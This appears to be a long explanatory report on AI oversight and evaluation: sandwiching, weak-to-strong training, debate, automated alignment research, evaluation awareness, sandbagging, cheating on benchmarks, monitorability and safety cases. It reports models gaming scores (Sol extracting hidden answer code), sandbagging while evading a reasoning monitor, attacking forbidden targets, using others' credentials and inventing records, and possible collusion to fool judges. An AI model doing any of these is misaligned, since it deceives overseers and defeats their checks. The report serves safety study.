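In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight on tasks where a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who then grade the results. This is called *sandwiching*. For example, people with no legal training could use a model to look for errors in contracts, and lawyers could check what they missed. The non-experts stand in for future experts who will have to supervise models that know more than they do.

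*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind. Participants who worked on difficult tasks with the help of an unreliable chat assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. This was encouraging because chatting with the model is about the most basic form of oversight.

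The result is weaker evidence about safety. People using the assistant can do better than the assistant alone and still fail often. If people alone were right 50% of the time and the assistant alone 60%, the two together could be right 70% of the time and would still be wrong on three tasks in ten. The assistant made mistakes, but it wasn't trained to be as convincing as possible.

Experts' time also limits what developers can learn this way. If lawyers grade 300 contracts and find no missed errors, the developer can claim a failure rate below 1%, but paying them to grade 30,000 would rarely be practical. And once a model is better than the best lawyers, no lawyer can grade its work. To get partly around this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. The graders can then look up an answer that neither the model nor its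 overseer has seen.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

Sandwiching is slow because it needs people as both overseers and graders. In 2023 Burns and colleagues tested a version that uses a small model as the overseer. The small model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The researchers wanted to know whether the stronger model could outperform the small one. This is possible if the stronger model already has most of the knowledge it needs, so that the labels mainly show it which task to do.

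The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

Here "weak" is the teacher's score, "result" is the stronger model's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is its score after learning from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the stronger model reaches 75%, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{75 - 60}{90 - 60} = 0.5,$$

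so the stronger model has recovered half the gap. A score of 0 means that it is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as if all the labels had been correct.

A PGR of 1 can therefore still mean a high failure rate, 10% in this example. The PGR also becomes unreliable when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. If the teacher scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a one-point error in the result changes the PGR by 0.5. Developers should report all three scores so that readers can see the failure rate as well as the PGR.

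Calculating the ceiling requires correct labels, so a developer can't work out the PGR for a task that nobody can check. The developer has to assume that a method that recovers most of the gap between two models would also recover most of the gap between people and a more capable model. This assumption is doubtful when the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern. A strong model may ignore random mistakes in its labels, but it could learn a consistent mistake, such as one that most people make, as though it were part of the task.

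### Debate

In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge may need to check only the one step they disagree on, which should be easier than finding the answer without help.

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that interacting with a stronger model can make a judge more accurate, but they compared only a few models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how the results change with the capability of the judge and the debaters. The debates lasted three rounds, and the judge could not see the source text that contained the answer. On three of four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth set, the capability of the judge and the debaters made little difference.

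These results suggest that a developer can improve debate by using a better judge, but they depend on the debaters really competing. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true.

Another known weakness of debate is the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with an error that the honest debater can't locate. The judge then has no single step to check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 on when debate remains reliable despite such arguments.

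Debate is also better suited to claims that can be broken into a chain of deductive steps, where one bad step is enough to refute the claim. A judgement that a model is safe usually depends on many uncertain findings, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of debate have no good way of combining them. A safety case built on debate would have to deal with this problem.

### What happens as the gap in capability grows

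Engels and colleagues also estimated how often a weaker model would succeed in overseeing a much stronger one. They measured capability with *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. A player with rating $E_G$ beats one with rating $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in 11. The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They then had models play four games as overseer and as opponent, and rated each model separately in each role. They fitted lines to show how these ratings rise with general capability.

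They used the lines to estimate the results of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, all five will succeed only about 59% of the time. The table gives the estimates for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of stages for each game.

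| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the hidden opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates fall further as the gap grows, and the estimate for debate levels off at about 50%.

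A developer shouldn't use these percentages as failure rates for real systems, because they are extrapolated from simplified games in which the researchers had to instruct the models to play the opponent. The models are also well behind those of 2026. A more useful finding is that the games differed in which side gained more from extra capability. In debate and Wargames, only the overseer gained. In Backdoor Code, the opponent gained more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a hidden function that worked. They were no better at hiding it once it worked.

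This trend can go either way, so a developer that relies on one model to monitor another should measure the trend for its own kind of oversight by testing the same monitor against increasingly capable models.

### Alignment research done by AI systems

AI companies hope to hand over a growing share of alignment research to AI systems, which would develop techniques and eventually help judge whether those techniques are good enough. Recent experiments suggest that AI systems can already develop techniques well if they can measure their progress with a score.

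Chen and colleagues compared their AI agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a training method and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the study's ten alignment failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about \$4 an hour to run, while the researchers received \$150 an hour.

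This comparison favours the agents because they could see each method's score and improve on it, while the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, and a little experimentation might have fixed some of these. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 2 points, the top one would appear about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

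Another 30 searches that started from the human ideas did no better than 30 searches in which the agents chose their own direction. People still contributed a great deal by choosing the failures and checking the benchmarks.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the weak-to-strong problem itself. The human researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat data and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about \$18,000, and reached 0.97.

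The method did less well on other tasks, reaching a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. This second method relied on the strong model's ability to judge an answer without any training, and the model was much weaker at this in coding.

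The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective" method, but in their technical account Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The 0.97 method therefore seems never to have been tested at production scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting judgements from the model was too simple, so one failed trial doesn't show that the approach can't work at that scale.

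The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries but had not predicted any of them. Some of these shortcuts also worked on test data that was harder than the training data or came from a different source, because that data had the same pattern. A method can therefore score well on unfamiliar data because a shortcut still works there.

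### Research without a score

For most research questions that matter, there is no ready-made way to score an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions with reliable graders. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers it couldn't find online, along with six days, \$3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the results as they would for a leading conference.

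The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but had made little progress on the questions. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours based on small tests, and used less than half their budget. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

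One of these mistakes would be especially dangerous in safety research. An agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal activity to detect unfamiliar data. When they failed, it concluded that no such method would help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". An agent that reasoned the same way about its successor might find no sign of deception in a few small tests and report that the successor was not deceptive.

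The agents also received many reviews from AI systems, which made many of the same criticisms as the human reviews. But the AI reviews listed the most serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When one reviewing tool was more lenient than the others, both agents gave its reviews too much weight. It is also unclear whether the stricter AI reviewers could recognise good work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. A developer that wants to use AI reviewers has to test them on good work as well.

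Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, their results differ sharply from those of Chen and colleagues, even though both studies used Claude Opus 4.8. The model made rapid progress in Chen and colleagues' study, where it received a score after each attempt, but little in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. Someone who had seen only the results from Chen and colleagues would have greatly overestimated how well the model would do in the other study.

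Experts could at least see the failures easily, and the agents honestly reported that their own reviews were negative. A later model might write papers that look much better without being more reliable, which would be a harder problem because the reviewers might then accept a wrong conclusion.

### Adding up evidence

Bowkis and colleagues worry that this could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. They point out that the overall conclusion could be badly wrong even if each piece of research is sound, because the pieces share assumptions.

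Suppose a new model is unsafe, and ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing this. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 10 million ($0.2^{10}$). But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss the problem. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5%, and another hundred studies based on the same theory wouldn't bring it below 5%.

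Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their training and are likely to have the same blind spots. The copies can produce research much faster than people can review it, and may make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose such mistakes, but here they might be discovered only after the company had deployed the model.

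### Conditions for deferring to AI systems

If AI systems become much faster and more capable than people, checking all of their work may no longer be practical. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what would have to be true before people let AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. It also allows for deferring to AI systems on some tasks while people keep control of others.

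The first condition is that the AI systems aren't *scheming*, or secretly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. The essay mostly assumes that developers have separately solved this and other problems that could make tests of behaviour very misleading, such as tampering with the training data or a model that behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

To trust a system with work that nobody can check, developers would need to test both its ability and its alignment, and they would need evidence that its good behaviour generalises to that work. As a rough target, Redwood Research suggests systems that match top human experts in safety research and judgement, and that do the work about as faithfully as people do. The systems would also have to stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of human work.

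Finally, the systems should be only a little more capable than the job requires. Less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. They would probably also be fast enough, so a developer would gain little by waiting for more capable ones.

The systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because part of their job would be to make their successors more trustworthy. Redwood Research hopes that a good enough start would lead to steady improvement, and tentatively puts the chance of managing the risks from such a start at over 90%. This figure is a personal judgement, and according to the essay, nobody really knows how good the start would have to be.

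By the essay's standard, people should defer once their best guess is that deferring is better than not deferring. If they were running out of time, they could reach that point while deferring was still extremely risky. The standard therefore sets no upper limit on the risk, although Redwood Research says that gaining more time for safety work would be far better than deferring in a rush.

### Does success on checkable tasks predict the rest?

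The main objection to this plan is that good results on tasks people can check may not predict behaviour on tasks they can't. Redwood Research assumes that, once scheming and similar problems have been dealt with, ordinary changes in the work over time are unlikely to make good tests highly misleading. But the plan also relies on the tests to predict behaviour on work that nobody can check, which is a much larger change.

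Bowkis and colleagues also worry relatively little about ordinary changes between training and use, because developers can keep training a model on data from real use. They worry more that the tests measure the wrong thing. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the model may learn only to predict their results. Nobody can check directly whether the training worked, because that would require a reliable way to grade the new tests.

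The experimental evidence is mixed. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found carried over to a hidden benchmark and to audits of a different kind, and Kutasov and colleagues found that training on ethical advice in chat improved models' behaviour when they used tools. The weak-to-strong methods transferred much less consistently. The rejected papers show that a model can do very well on scored research and badly on open-ended research, although they are evidence more of poor judgement than of bad intentions.

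All of these tests had a grader, so none of them can establish whether a method works on tasks that people cannot check. Nobody can measure the failure rate on such tasks, but results on checkable ones may still be useful evidence. People often trust a surgeon or an engineer whose work they can't judge, partly because of that person's record on work that others could judge. A good record is less reassuring for AI systems, because their strengths and weaknesses differ from ours and training may have selected for work that looks good to reviewers.

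A developer can test its extrapolation before relying on it by sorting tasks by how long an expert needs to check the result, then using those that are quicker to check to predict the failure rate on those that take longer. Suppose the rate is 1% for results that take ten minutes to check, 2% for those that take an hour and 4% for those that take a day. The developer might predict 8% for results that take two weeks, record the prediction, and then pay experts to check them. If the experts find a rate of about 8%, the developer has some reason to extrapolate one step further, but a rate of 25% would mean that the tasks that are quicker to check are a poor guide.

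Even a series of correct predictions wouldn't rule out a sudden change when a model becomes able to mislead all of its reviewers. Each new step should therefore be small, and people should keep making the decisions that would be hard to reverse.

The developer can also measure how well its reviewers detect errors in research. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share it finds is an estimate of $d$. If the second team finds 60 of 100 hidden errors, the developer knows that a review that finds no errors is weak evidence that there are none, and it can see which kinds of error its reviewers miss. The estimate may be too high for real research, because the first team can plant only kinds of error that a person has thought of or a model has generated.

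## Allowing for tests that give misleading results

Besides reviewers missing errors, other problems may make a good result less reliable than it looks. The model may recognise the test, show less than its full ability, or score well without doing the task properly. The test may also contain faulty questions or ones that the model saw in training. Each problem needs its own correction, and sometimes a decision-maker can only disregard the result.

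### When the model recognises the test

A model with *evaluation awareness* can detect that it is being tested, and it may behave differently as a result. OpenAI has found that this ability grows with each generation of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The clues include inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. A newer model may therefore detect a test that an earlier one did not.

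Testers usually detect a model's awareness of being tested by searching its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Apollo found remarks about being in a test in 41% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

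Suppose a model completes 1,000 runs without a failure, but in 400 of them it shows signs of knowing it is being tested. If the developer discards those 400, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate, instead of 0.3%. The developer is then assuming that the model would also have behaved well in the 400 if it hadn't noticed the test. Without that assumption, the bound is just over 40%, because all 400 might have been failures.

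To narrow that range, the developer has to find out how awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing the internal activity that Anthropic associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more in some scenarios, which suggests that its awareness had made the original results look too good. The size of such an increase is a rough guide to how much to discount the results. But interfering with a model's internal activity can disturb it in other ways, so the developer should check that suppressing unrelated activity doesn't have the same effect.

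Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who compared six models' results on a test called Respecting Warnings with their behaviour in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but only 23% of the time when they inferred that they should resist malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but a developer that assumed awareness always improves a model's results would have corrected these in the wrong direction.

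A model may also misbehave because it thinks its environment is simulated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its actions. A developer shouldn't dismiss the attacks for this reason, because AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their task.

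### When the model does not show its full ability

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can be falsely reassuring, because the testers may have failed to get the model's best work. This is called *under-elicitation*. OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more training, longer runs or different software around the model could all raise the scores.

Refusals are the easiest cause to correct for. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, and a score of 80% counts as a warning sign. Astra scored 63%, or 38 correct answers, but it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of these as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 answers. This correction is deliberately pessimistic, but Astra would have reached the threshold with only 10 of the 16 extra answers.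 On two other tests, the same correction added 4 and 7 points and did not move Astra's score across the threshold.

*Sandbagging*, in which a model underperforms on purpose, is harder to correct for. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor flagged nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment measured what Astra can do when instructed, so it is not evidence that Astra sandbags by choice.

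To check whether a model is holding back on a test, the developer can briefly train a copy of it on correct answers to similar questions. If the copy's score jumps by more than such brief training could plausibly explain, that suggests the model had been holding back. The developer can also leave a margin based on experience with earlier models. If a month of work on prompts and tools raised the previous model's score by 12 points, a new model that scores 70% on its first attempt should not count as safely below a threshold of 80%.

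### When the model games the scoring

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

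METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, which differ only in how they score the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

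The best figure depends on the decision. A customer who wants finished software should count cheating as failure, because the work isn't done. Someone deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold shouldn't rely on that figure, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead looked at other test scores supplied by OpenAI and at the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

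All three estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating. Testers can look for it by reading transcripts and rerunning the finished work against checks the model could not access. If they miss some, even the lowest estimate is too high.

A scoring rule can reward the wrong thing even when the model doesn't cheat. On a test of medical answers called HealthBench Professional, longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This reduced Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 gave longer answers, and its score fell further, from 57.2 to 51.8. OpenAI knows the direction and approximate size of the distortion, so it can correct the score and still use it.

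### When the test is faulty or familiar

A surprisingly high score can be a reason to examine the test. Suppose 50 of the 500 problems in a coding test have faulty checks that reject every correct solution. A model that solves all 500 problems correctly can then score at most 90%. A model that scores 96% must have passed at least 30 of the faulty problems, so it has probably seen the expected answers or found a way round the checks.

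Faults in a safety test often hide a model's failures. For example, a developer might run 300 tests of whether a model will use a forbidden tool, but the tool doesn't work in 120 of them. If the tests record no use of the tool, they support a failure rate below 1.7%, rather than the 1% that 300 working tests would support. Before relying on such a result, the developer should check that a model instructed to misbehave can do so in the test.

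Developers can detect *contamination*, where a model saw the test items or very similar ones in training, by writing new items and comparing the scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because in one task Astra used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol. The ability is therefore real, but the score on the new items measures it better. If a model scores 90% on old items and 70% on equally difficult new ones, the developer should use 70%.

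Comparisons between models can be unfair even when every test item is new. OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, and it acknowledges that this is partly why those models do badly. Half of the prompts come from an attacking program that OpenAI did not use in Astra's training. This is a good precaution against Astra being familiar with the attacks, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

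### Why monitorability matters to approval

*Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It matters because a developer often approves a model on the assumption that a monitor will stop most of its failures. In the earlier example, the developer accepts one irreversible failure a month. If its monitor stopped 90% of failures instead of 99%, the developer would need ten times as many clean trials of the model itself.

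Poor monitorability also makes the tests less informative. Testers often read a model's reasoning to find out whether it recognised a test, cheated or misunderstood the task. If the model writes down less of its reasoning, testers will find fewer problems even if there are just as many.

### GPT-6 Astra's alignment and monitorability

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 as its "most aligned model", but reported that it was harder to monitor than Sol. The table compares the two models, and its last three rows relate to how easily they can be monitored.

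| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target during very hard cybersecurity tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unwanted outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in a replay of 54,218 coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Controlled the form or content of its reasoning when told to | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve without written reasoning, in human time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
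| Deliberately wrong answers caught by a monitor of its reasoning, when told to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

The 55.4% is for Sol's highest reasoning setting, and OpenAI reported 48% for the same kind of test in its launch announcement. The figures for controlling reasoning cover chains of thought of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control. AISI measured the maths result and warned that contamination may have inflated it. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

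Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's, mainly because it was shorter, but its actions alone were easier for a monitor to judge. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the forbidden target, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. But averaged over a broader set of tests, this kind of monitor also did worse on Astra than on Sol.

Transformer called the claim about alignment irresponsible, because OpenAI knew that the most important evidence for it was questionable. It quoted Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. He was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to almost zero, because he thought this suggested that OpenAI had covered up particular problems without removing their cause. Some of OpenAI's own staff were also worried, including Tomek Korbak, a safety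 researcher, who said that monitorability "has no good substitute now".

METR had anticipated this difficulty about ten weeks before the release. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI updated the system card six days after the release, saying that it had built the tests about warnings and blocked actions after Astra finished training. It said it had designed the test with the forbidden target after the Hugging Face incident and hadn't created matching training exercises, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI also acknowledged that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every limit. On monitorability, it replied that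 most of the worrying results came from experiments in which it had told the model to evade monitors. It regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one.

This answers the suspicion that OpenAI trained directly on its tests, but Astra would still score zero if it behaved well only where it expected someone to notice. The replayed coding tasks are better evidence because they came from real work, but their results count only what a monitor flagged. If the monitor was less than half as likely to detect a serious failure by Astra as one by Sol, Astra could have had just as many. OpenAI's results don't suggest such a large drop in detection for ordinary tasks, but they don't rule it out. The office tests are useful because they count outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, which testers can see without reading the model's reasoning.

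Together, the results are reasonable evidence that Astra causes fewer problems than Sol in everyday work, but much weaker evidence about rare failures that a model might try to conceal. Someone approving Astra for high-stakes work should therefore give little weight to the zero results and require safeguards that still work if the model hides its reasoning.

### Realistic tests, limits and outside testers

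OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and *adversarial auditing*. In these audits, according to Infobae, AI agents use a lot of computing power to search for failures. The audits found models that had used other people's credentials and invented records without telling the user. Such audits can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but they can't show how common failures are because they are designed to find them.

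OpenAI estimates how common failures are by replaying real tasks. It took past coding work by its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model produce that turn while another AI system simulated the tools. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these replays, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than the 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement. The replays can't reveal awareness that the model doesn't express. They also come from OpenAI's staff, whose work differs from outside customers' work, and they can't include uses that nobody has tried yet.

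A developer can also set limits that stop a model from moving to the next stage. OpenAI now requires Astra-type models to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has promised to withhold scaling if the company's ability to monitor alignment falls below "a certain level", but Transformer objects that nobody outside the company knows what that level is. The limit did not prevent OpenAI from later releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

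A limit on evaluation awareness would have a further weakness if it counted only what the model writes. Suppose a company refuses to approve any model that mentions being tested in more than 5% of runs. The easiest way to comply is to train the model not to mention testing, which would leave the awareness in place and make it harder to detect. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since such training can teach a model to conceal its intentions. A limit that also counted signs of awareness in the model's internal activity would be harder to satisfy this way.

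Outside testers have less reason than developers do to interpret a doubtful result generously. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire had agreed to work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there. Among other things, they will check whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

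This access should help with questions that outsiders can't answer by testing a finished model, such as whether training taught it to avoid detection. But outside testers face the same problem of evaluation awareness as everyone else, and they depend on the company's terms. METR's post on Sol needed OpenAI's approval. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under the new agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of testers but points out that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

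## Setting out the case for use: safety cases

A developer that has described the new use, chosen a limit and corrected its test results still has to explain why those results justify going ahead. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and military aircraft manufacturers have since adopted them.

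*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the method for developers of the most capable AI systems. It defines deployment to include applying a system to certain real-world tasks as well as releasing it to certain users. By this definition, a company that moves a model it already uses to a new kind of work is making a new deployment decision, which the old safety case may not cover.

### The parts of a safety case

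A safety case starts with a *claim*, such as "this agent will not send customer data outside the company". The *evidence* might be the logs of 3,000 test runs in which the agent sent none. The *argument* is the reason the logs support the claim, for example that the tests included every tool that could send data and the testers confirmed that each tool worked. The *setting* is the conditions under which the claim applies, including the model version, tools, users and safeguards.

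Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A reader can see that the tests went well, but not why good results on them should rule out the attacks.

Most claims are too broad to test directly, so the developer breaks them into smaller ones. It also needs a claim that the smaller ones cover everything that matters. If a developer shows that its agent can't leak data by email or through the web, someone should ask whether it could do so through printers or shared folders. A good case also lists its *defeaters*, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and explains what the developer has done about each.

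### Three lines of argument

The developer can make three main arguments: that the system is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system attempted it, or that the system can be trusted not to attempt it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which developers are expected to move through these arguments in that order as models become more capable.

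| Argument | Evidence it needs | Change that weakens it most |
|---|---|---|
| The system is unable to do the harm | Tests of dangerous abilities that get the system's best work | A more capable model, or new tools and access |
| Safeguards would prevent the harm | Attacks on the safeguards by people and models trying hard to defeat them | Longer runs, less human checking, or a model that can outwit its monitor |
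| The system can be trusted | Held-out tests, audits, and evidence about training and the model's internal activity | New kinds of task, or a model that recognises tests |

Inability is the simplest of the three arguments to establish, because a system that can't do something won't do it by accident, by design or at a user's request. It is also usually the first to fail when a developer extends a system's use. The coding agent in the earlier example couldn't leak code during its supervised sessions because it had no network access. Once the company connects it to a network, that argument no longer holds, even though the model hasn't changed.

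An argument from safeguards lasts longer because it can assume that the model will misbehave. It fails when the safeguards no longer cover what the model can do, or when nobody is available to respond to an alert. An argument from trust could in principle hold through all of these changes, since a system with no tendency to cause harm needs less monitoring. But it is the hardest to support, for the same reasons that transfer is uncertain and good test results are ambiguous.

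Developers can combine the arguments, and the right mix depends on the stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important as the model gains access to more of the world. A case that was convincing during training can therefore fail at deployment because its strongest part, the closed sandbox, is gone.

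### A safety case based on debate

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues, who did most of their work at AISI, published the fullest example of a safety case based on a single alignment technique, debate between two models. It is a sketch, in which they wrote out the argument a developer would need and marked where the evidence didn't exist yet.

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. One copy of the model advises staff and can't run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, it works for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The sketch covers only the agent. The adviser would need a separate case, since it could mislead, manipulate or blackmail staff, and the developer would also have to argue that the two copies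 are no more dangerous together than apart.

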